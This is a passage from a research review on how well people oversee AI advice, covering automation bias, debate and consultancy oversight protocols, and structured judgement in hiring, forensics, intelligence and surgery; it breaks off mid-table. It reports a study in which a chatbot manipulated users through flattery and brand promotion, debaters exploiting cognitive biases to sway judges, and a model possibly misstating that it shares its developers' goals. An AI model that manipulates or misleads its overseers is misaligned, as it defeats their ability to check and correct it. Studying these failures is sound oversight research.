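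The favourable and unfavourable experiments used different tasks, so they don't establish why forcing works in some cases and fails in others. One plausible explanation is that thinking harder helps more on some tasks than on others. Someone who rushed through an easy question may spot the error on a second look. But a physician who has already listened carefully to a faint heart murmur has little more evidence to consider, and may trust a confident system that disagrees over their own judgment.

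### Making the advice easier to check

Results have been mixed on whether explaining the reasons for a system's advice helps people spot bad ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations could make people more likely to accept advice even when it was wrong. *Who Does What?* cites a similar finding by Steyvers and colleagues for language models, whose explanations led users to overestimate how accurate the answers were.

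Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies of over-reliance on AI advice, with 731 participants in total. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. For example, a reviewer who is told "this command is unsafe because line 14 deletes the production database" can check that line. If the explanation is "this command is safe because it follows good practice", the reviewer has to read the whole script to verify it. That explanation may still sound reassuring, so a reviewer could accept it and become more confident without learning anything about the script.

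The same principle may explain a result by de Jong and colleagues, also cited in *AI Watchdog*. They showed people part of the AI's solution and left them to work out the rest. People relied less on wrong answers than they did with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. A complete solution demands less thought but is probably easier to check.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports conflicting findings on showing people evidence against a recommendation. In some studies, this led people to consider the recommendation for longer, while in others it only added to their mental workload. The survey also reports that experts in a field rely less on explanations of a single recommendation, because they can judge the raw data themselves, and care more about how the system works in general.

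A simpler change is to have the system describe a case without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical training, who chose between sending medical help and sending the police to a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of algorithm only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

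A flag leaves the last step of the reasoning to the person, so it may work partly as a mild form of cognitive forcing. The equivalent in a coding agent would be a prompt that reads "this deletes three branches on the shared server" instead of "this command is safe". The experiment measured whether decisions differed between groups of patients, not how often the decisions were right, so it can't show whether people would also rely less on correct flags.

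### Whether crowd workers exaggerate the bias

Many of these experiments recruit people online and pay them a small fee. Someone who earns a few pounds for reading emissions tables has little reason to check them carefully, so the results may not apply well to doctors or security engineers. Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathology professionals gives some support for this view. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI was about 0.18 lower among those with over 15 years' experience than among those with under five.

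Low motivation is not the whole explanation. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked. But participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the seven scored tables, and their errors clustered on the questions that required specialist knowledge, so they seem to have been trying. Experts may differ from crowd workers in such tasks more in knowledge than in effort, and extra knowledge would help most with the mistakes that crowd workers missed most often.

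Expertise does not remove the bias either. In the emergency experiment, clinicians followed biased recommendations, as untrained participants did. More than half of Rosbach and colleagues' participants had over 15 years' experience, and estimating tumour cells is routine in their profession. Schlicker and colleagues' study of physicians is weaker evidence because nearly half of the sample reported no professional experience and only about one in ten specialised in cardiology. However, experience did not affect its results.

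None of these experts was treating a real patient. They could not order another test or ask a colleague, and nobody would suffer from their mistakes. Higher stakes might make them more careful, and heavy workloads might make them less careful. The evidence suggests that crowd workers probably make more mistakes than experts would, but that wrong advice sways trained people too.

### Longer answers and conversations

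Most advice in these experiments is a single number or label, but language models produce plans, drafts and conversations, which are much harder to accept or reject as a whole. Ghosh and colleagues studied plans by having 214 participants carry out five writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and then a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing question (except in the control group) and rated it again.

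One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed, and a third did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental workload, while asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" question more helpful, so a developer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the less effective design.

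The study provides less evidence about under-reliance, because only two tasks had no planted flaw and one of those was a short warm-up about a library notice. If the question about assumptions also made people suspicious of good plans, the study had little chance of detecting it.

In conversations with a chatbot, a short warning may work better than a forced pause. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. A separate program monitored the conversations and, in some groups, warned participants when it detected manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any help and 53.7% with a plain warning. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly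 from either figure. Briefing people about manipulation in advance did not significantly help, whether or not they had to respond.

The plain warning made people less likely to follow bad advice, but it did not make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. The researchers did not measure whether warnings also made people less likely to follow good recommendations, so the warning did not necessarily improve their decisions.

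Deciding before seeing the AI's answer becomes difficult when the AI's work is long. A physician can classify a heart sound in seconds, but a programmer who had to write a 2,000-line change before seeing the agent's version would have no use for the agent. Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions avoids this problem because a reviewer can ask what a plan assumes without first doing the work. They tested it on essays and summaries, where a missed flaw is usually visible in the draft, but a flaw in a plan for changing live software may become visible only after the agent has acted.

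## Experiments on people who judge models with an oversight protocol

Some overseers lack the expertise to check a model's answer themselves. A reviewer with no legal training, for example, can't directly check a model's verdict that a contract is unenforceable, but can question the model, consider the case for the opposite answer or look up the law. Research on how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model is called scalable oversight. A protocol is a fixed set of rules for what the judge sees and does before deciding. To test one, researchers give people questions from outside their field and compare their verdicts with known answers.

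In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. The experimenter usually picks the answer at random, so the model argues for the correct one half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would choose itself, as an ordinary chatbot does. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers. The theory behind debate assumes that judges find true claims easier to believe than false ones under cross-examination, and these experiments test whether real judges do.

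### Copying the model as a baseline

Anyone can match a model's accuracy by accepting whatever it answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, a protocol that takes lay judges from 55% to 72% has helped them less than an instruction to copy would have. On questions with two possible answers, a judge's gain over copying is:

gain = (1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected − a × share of right answers rejected

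Here *a* is the model's accuracy. The gain is positive only if the judge rejects wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones, so copying the model's answers gets harder to beat as models improve. The threshold is 3 times for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 times for one that is right 95% of the time. For the gain to be positive, a judge who catches half of the model's mistakes must reject fewer than one in six right answers in the first case and fewer than one in 38 in the second.

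Copying would still be useless as a safety check because it catches no mistakes. A protocol that lowers overall accuracy may therefore be worth using where missed mistakes would do serious harm.

### Reading arguments for both answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used open consultancy as the baseline. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model, an OpenAI chatbot from 2023, had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right.

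Participants first gave their own answer and a probability. To counter confirmation bias, half of them then read an argument written by the model for each of the two options. Everyone then questioned the model freely, without searching the web, and gave a final answer. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

Participants were right 55% of the time at the start. At the end, those who had read the arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The planned tests found no overall benefit. The margin of error on the 4-point difference is about ±6 points, so the arguments may have raised accuracy by as much as 10 points or lowered it by about 2. Neither group did better than copying, and the group without arguments did significantly worse.

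In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments improved accuracy on questions that the model had got wrong. The arguments seem to have made participants less ready to follow the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's answer by about 5 without the arguments and by about 3 with them. The researchers found no loss of accuracy on questions that the model had got right, though one would expect such caution to cause some. Each group had only 96 cases in which the model had been wrong, so the result needs repeating in an experiment designed to test it.

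Across both groups, participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They therefore rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but they needed to do so more than three times as often to be more accurate than the model alone.

Even those 72 cases overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had earlier given the wrong one. In another 12, the participant had made a mistake, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. People would find fewer contradictions in a more consistent model.

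### A better Brier score without better judgement

The group that had not read the arguments nevertheless did better on one measure. The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities come to what turns out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is a squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Some researchers add the squared errors for both options, which doubles the score, so values from different papers may not be comparable. In this experiment, the score was 0.329 without the arguments and 0.376 with them.

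Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each group trusted the model. Suppose two judges always follow the model and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but one gives each answer a probability of 80% of being right and the other gives 60%.

| Probability given to the model's answers | Brier score, model right 75% of the time | Brier score, model right 50% of the time |
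|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The more trusting judge scores better with the first model and worse with the second, although neither judge has evaluated anything. The group without arguments similarly benefited from trusting a model that was usually right, and could have lost its advantage with a less reliable one.

### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside evidence. For each of 48 questions from the same four fields, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom stated a probability, read an answer by GPT-4 and revised the probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and revised it again. Half of them also received research guidance, six questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, one of these was about the exact meaning of a particular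 word. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

| Experiment | What participants could use | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation with the model | 69% |
| First | Conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Main | Web research and the model's answer | 74% |
| Main | Web research, the model's answer and guidance | 73% |
| Main | Web research alone (10 people, not randomised) | 73% |
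| Both | Nothing but the model's answer, copied every time | 75% |

The 106 participants did roughly 1,700 hours of research between them and were no more accurate than if they had copied GPT-4. The guidance made no significant difference overall. Among the first 67 people, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. That gap did not reappear among the other 39, who could earn $15 for every right answer.

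When the model's answer was right, participants with guidance moved less towards it than those without, but when it was wrong, they moved just as far. Guidance should have the opposite effect. However, experts who reviewed the guidance for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, so the experiment shows little about what better guidance could achieve.

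Research raised people's confidence in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. The participants' notes suggest a reason, which is that some of them took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. Up to a point, that is reasonable. Suppose 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. A person who starts at 75% and finds nothing should move up to 81%:

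0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.81

But the same person's confidence would drop to zero on the 30% of wrong answers that the research exposed, so their average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of confirmation bias. There were only twelve wrong answers, and anyone who had trusted the model too little before the research could have become more confident without being biased.

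The ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were about as accurate on average, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for those who saw the model's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, and another two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, the wider spread may be chance, but it would also be expected if seeing the model's answer pulled weak and strong researchers towards the same verdicts.

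### People who answer what they know

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a pattern that fits a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, people who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all.

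People can score higher than they or the model would alone by answering the questions they know and copying the model's answers to the rest, without evaluating its arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. This strategy gives an accuracy of 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. If a later model correctly answers every question the person knows, the strategy is no more accurate than copying all of the model's answers.

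The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because people probably talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also can't explain the gains on Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. On that task, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy. People may have contributed some skill there, such as deciding what to ask about a story.

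### When the adviser argues for a random side

Several studies have found that people judge better after a debate than after a consultancy. In experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023, the advisers could read a text that the judges could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, but that they became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

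In all of these comparisons, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. This even split has a statistical advantage and imitates a model that nobody has reason to trust. But in ordinary use, people know that the model is usually right and may believe it for that reason. A consultant assigned a side at random has no such record, so these experiments leave out the bias that comes from knowing which answer the model itself would give.

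That bias can arise even if the judge never sees an answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The evaluator knows what the model claims and has seen it perform well on many other tasks. A model assigned a side at random may also argue less convincingly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held.

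In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added open consultancy to this kind of comparison, using weak LLMs as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Judges reached better verdicts with debate when the model's own answer was wrong, but worse ones when that answer was right.

### Debate before judges with prior beliefs

More recent experiments have tested debate on people who already hold an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancy in which the AI argued for a randomly chosen side. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with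 mainstream views and 5 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could be due to chance.

The published breakdown makes it possible to estimate how much of this lead depends on the random side. Judges were right in 84% of sessions in which the consultant defended the truth and 37% of those in which it defended a falsehood. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been:

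0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%

That is slightly better than the 70% after debate, and copying the consultant would have given 75%. People would probably have trusted a more reliable consultant more, which would have brought them closer to 75% but also made them accept more of its mistakes. The random side also affects the Brier score. Here consultancy scored worse than debate (0.335 against 0.231), as one would expect when a trusted adviser is wrong half the time.

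Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 participants across five versions of the experiment. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Consultancy, with the consultant's side chosen at random, barely changed it, from 51% to 49%.

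The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates and 80 heard a consultant, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy of 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

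Debate may have helped people revise false beliefs, but they would have been far more accurate if they had copied the answers of either Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. These models served as the study's weaker judges, chosen because they were less capable than the debater. Before reading any debate, and without instructions to adopt a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 93%.

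Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Of those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same analysis. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who relied on them would need another way to decide most cases. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, hardly more often than individual judges, and discussion among judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

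A debater can also persuade people by means unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used a style meant to exploit a known cognitive bias. Verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 14), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only arguments that had already swayed at least one LLM judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. But training debaters to win would similarly select for persuasive arguments.

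Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because the study used only four stories. The side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two pairs of stories may have differed in difficulty.

### Old models, lay judges and questions with two answers

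Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple protocols they tested. Their models date from 2023, and a current model would probably write better arguments and more useful guidance. It would also be right more often, which makes it harder for judges to do better than copying its answers and harder for lay people to find its mistakes. Experiments with LLM judges also suggest that stronger models are harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

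Expert judges would have caught more of the mistakes in law and medicine. Lay people stand in for experts facing a model that knows more than the experts do, and nobody knows how well this substitution works. Experts have methods for checking unfamiliar claims in their field, while a lay person with 20 minutes may not know which sources to trust.

Questions with two options make the judge's task easier because one option is always right, so a person who finds a serious flaw in the case for A has good reason to choose B. Someone reviewing a long research report has no set alternatives to choose between and may have to notice an error that nobody has mentioned. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" also has two options, but the reasons for it may be scattered through thousands of lines of code, and a debate helps only if one of the debaters finds them.

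As of their March 2026 paper, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The debate experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues did not test this, because both assigned the consultant a side at random. In a direct test, all the judges would learn which answer the model prefers and how often it is right, half of them would also hear a debate, and the researchers would report how many right and wrong answers each group rejected.

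## Trials of structured judgement in hiring, forensics, intelligence and medicine

Employers, crime laboratories, intelligence agencies and hospitals used structured procedures long before AI systems needed oversight. Some studies in these fields have an advantage over most oversight experiments because they track the outcomes of judgements, such as how well a new employee works or whether a patient survives. The results are more mixed than the procedures' popularity suggests.

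### Structured and unstructured interviews

In an unstructured job interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale, much as an LLM judge does with a rubric. Researchers compare the two by their validity, the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance. If both are normally distributed, validity has a simple interpretation:

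chance that the higher-rated of two candidates performs better = ½ + arcsin(validity)/π

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the validity of many selection methods and ranked structured interviews first. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an average validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. At those validities, the higher-rated of two candidates would turn out better 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% after unstructured ones.

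Validity varies a lot around these averages. By the same estimates, the validity of structured interviews falls below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, which makes them no better than an average unstructured interview. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, point out that validity varies more for structured interviews than for the other leading methods. "Structured" covers up to 18 features, of which a typical study uses six, so two structured interviews may have little in common. Eloquent candidates can also impress interviewers despite the rating scales, even for jobs that require little talking.

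### A dispute about corrections

Other analysts have reached very different figures. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed the data from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) and found no advantage for structured interviews.

| Estimate of validity for job performance | Structured | Unstructured |
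|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Oh and colleagues, main correction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Oh and colleagues, also adjusted for missing studies | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The first three rows use the same data and differ only in their statistical methods. Employers can measure job performance only in the people they hire. If they hire only candidates who interview well, those employees' interview ratings vary less than those of all applicants, and the correlation between ratings and performance comes out too low. Statisticians call this range restriction and scale the correlation up to compensate.

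In these data, the uncorrected correlations between interview ratings and job performance were 0.27 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Correcting only for unreliable ratings of job performance raises them to 0.34 and 0.24. Oh and colleagues then multiply the first figure by about 1.6 and the second by 2.3. They assume that hiring narrowed the observed ratings equally for both kinds of interview. Unstructured ratings contain more random error, which hiring on other grounds does not narrow. Their assumption therefore implies that the underlying differences between candidates narrowed more for unstructured interviews, so those interviews get the larger correction.

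Sackett and colleagues object to large corrections of this kind. About 80% of the studies in such analyses test existing employees, whom the company had usually hired by another method. If that method correlates 0.5 or less with the interview, the spread of interview ratings normally shrinks by no more than 10%, so little correction is needed. Applying a figure from studies of applicants to all the others would inflate the result.

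In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues defended their view that severe range restriction is uncommon. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call Sackett and colleagues' new ranking "flawed and misleading". They argue, among other things, that differences between methods in the ranking may partly reflect different amounts of uncorrected restriction.

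The adjustment for missing studies is less persuasive. Researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, so Oh and colleagues checked whether the published results formed a lopsided pattern and added hypothetical studies until it was symmetrical. They added 19 studies to the 106 on structured interviews and none to the 39 on unstructured ones. Since nobody can check whether those 19 studies exist, Oh and colleagues themselves call the adjusted figures a sensitivity test.

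Structured interviews probably predict job performance better than unstructured ones, because their correlations with it were higher even before the disputed corrections. But the raw correlations with success in training were almost identical (0.21 and 0.20). These comparisons are also between studies of different employers and jobs, not experiments that randomly assign candidates to one kind of interview. Companies that structure their interviews may also measure performance more carefully.

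Structured interviews may help largely by reducing noise. In *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004) calculated that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicts job performance as well as one structured interview. They found only mixed support for the hypothesis that reliability fully explains why structured interviews predict performance better. An employer with several interviewers can still get some of the benefit of structure by averaging their separate ratings of a candidate.

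### Delaying the overall verdict

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony extended this approach from hiring to business decisions in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Their mediating assessments protocol has three main steps. Suppose a company is considering buying a competitor:

1. The board decides in advance which attributes matter, such as the quality of the competitor's management and the likely savings.
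2. Different people assess each attribute from the facts, without knowing the other assessments.
3. The board reviews the assessments one at a time, and only then discusses whether to buy.

The procedure is meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression of one attribute improves the ratings of the others. A director who admires the competitor's chief executive might otherwise be too optimistic about the savings. Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview that the NZ Herald carried, that an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition". Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe reducing noise as a primary objective in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a chapter of *Noise*.

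This rationale comes mostly from research on hiring. In the 1950s, Kahneman designed an interview for the Israeli army in which interviewers rated six traits separately before giving an overall intuitive rating. By his account in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the new interviews predicted soldiers' performance better than the old ones, and the intuitive rating did as well as the sum of the six trait ratings. The protocol therefore delays intuition instead of excluding it.

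The separate parts of the protocol have support, but testing the whole would require some boards to use it and others to decide as usual. This would be difficult because a company makes few acquisitions and never learns how the ones it rejected would have turned out. Sackett and colleagues provide indirect support for combining separate assessments. When they took every combination of five selection methods, such as interviews and ability tests, the average validity was 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the best single method.

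That figure is based on combining the scores with a formula, and evidence suggests that intuition does this less well. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues compared formulas with experts who combined the same kinds of information in their heads. On average, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. A company that followed the protocol but then let the board overrule the assessments might lose some of the benefit.

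### Keeping case information from forensic examiners

Fingerprint examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and decide whether the same finger made both. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five examiners a pair of prints each, which they had matched in real cases years earlier. The examiners did not recognise the prints, and a colleague told them they were the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

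That experiment had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the story from ordinary inconsistency. Dror and Charlton's follow-up, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), included a comparison. Six examiners each reviewed eight pairs from their own past cases, four of them with information that pointed away from their original verdict, such as that the suspect had confessed. They changed 4 of 24 verdicts with this information and 2 of 24 without it. Some of the changes were therefore probably ordinary inconsistency, and the experiment was too small to measure the effect of the information accurately.

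The effect may also appear in DNA analysis, which sounds more objective. For *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts the DNA evidence from a real rape case without the background. The original analysts had concluded that the mixture could include one suspect's DNA, and they knew that another suspect had testified against him. Only one of the 17 agreed with them, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. The case information may have caused the disagreement, but so may differences between the laboratories.

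The best contrary result comes from Hall and Player's *Will the introduction of an emotional context affect fingerprint analysis and decision-making?* (2008). They gave 70 fingerprint experts the same mark and told some that it came from a forgery and others a murder. Many in the murder group felt that the information had affected them, but their verdicts did not differ from the forgery group's. However, the type of crime gave no hint about whether the mark was the suspect's, so the study tested whether emotion sways examiners, while the experiments by Dror and colleagues used information that suggested an answer.

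A confession is real evidence, so an examiner who takes it into account may be right more often. The problem is that a court will count it twice. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 100 before a confession that is 20 times as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one. The fingerprint evidence alone is 5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty:

odds of guilt = (1/100) × 20 × 5 = 1

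The court should put the probability at 50%. If the confession leads the examiner to report the fingerprint evidence as 100 times as likely, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. Withholding the confession from the examiner keeps the two pieces of evidence independent.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues describe a procedure for forensic comparison, linear sequential unmasking, in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015). The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene, records its features and states how confident they are in them. They then see the suspect's print. They may revise the first record within limits, but must document any change. Information that the comparison does not require, such as a confession, stays hidden. The first step resembles the cognitive forcing designs that make people record an answer before they see an AI's advice, but linear sequential unmasking also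 restricts later revisions.

In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (2015), a study of routine practice, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues had 170 examiners mark the features they saw in one print before and after seeing a second. In 90% of the cases where they declared a match, the examiners had added or removed features. Some of these changes were no doubt corrections, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. But some may have come from looking for features that the second print had led them to expect, which is a reason to record the features of the first print before seeing the second.

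None of these studies shows that the full sequential unmasking procedure makes verdicts more accurate. A good test would randomly assign examiners to sequential unmasking or normal practice and give them prints whose source is known, some with accurate case information and some with misleading information. Without the accurate information, the trial could measure only the errors that withholding information prevents, not those it causes.

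### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most credible, then considers how far that conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong. British and American government manuals recommend the technique.

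Counting the evidence against each hypothesis can give the wrong answer when one hypothesis was much more likely to begin with. Suppose that 90% of ships on a certain route carry ordinary cargo and 10% carry weapons. A ship shows two suspicious signs, each twice as common among ships with weapons:

odds of ordinary cargo = (90/10) × ½ × ½ = 2.25

The ship is still 69% likely to carry ordinary cargo. But in the table, both signs count against ordinary cargo and neither counts against weapons, so an analyst who only compared the columns would suspect weapons.

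Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had recently learned it. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given how common the tribes were and some of the person's characteristics. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Those who used the technique judged the usefulness of the evidence somewhat better, but their estimates were slightly less accurate and less likely to add up to 100%.

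Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and they were less likely than the others to use the information about how common each tribe was. Evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed. Because the two papers describe the same 50 people, they count as one trial. Because the trained analysts did not follow all the steps, it is unclear whether the technique is poor or merely hard to carry out.

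Later experiments, however, have given the technique little more support. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. Their 227 participants' judgements were no more coherent with the technique than without it. In an experiment by Whitesmith, the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

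*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), by Dhami, Belton and colleagues, tested the layout of the table. People showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence ran across the top, but not with the standard layout, which reverses the two. Most of the intelligence analysts in a second study showed no confirmation bias. If that is typical, the technique may have little bias to remove in analysts, the people Heuer designed it for. An older experiment by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, the most favourable to the technique, is consistent with this, because the technique reduced confirmation bias only in people without experience of intelligence analysis.

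Two simple calculations improved the estimates of Mandel and colleagues' analysts much more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together these steps reduced the average error by 61%, without any change in how the analysts reasoned.

### Surgical checklists

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, someone reads out questions, such as whether this is the right patient and whether the team has given antibiotics.

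Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the checklist to 0.8% of about 4,000 afterwards, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were recording the results. In the four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

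Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
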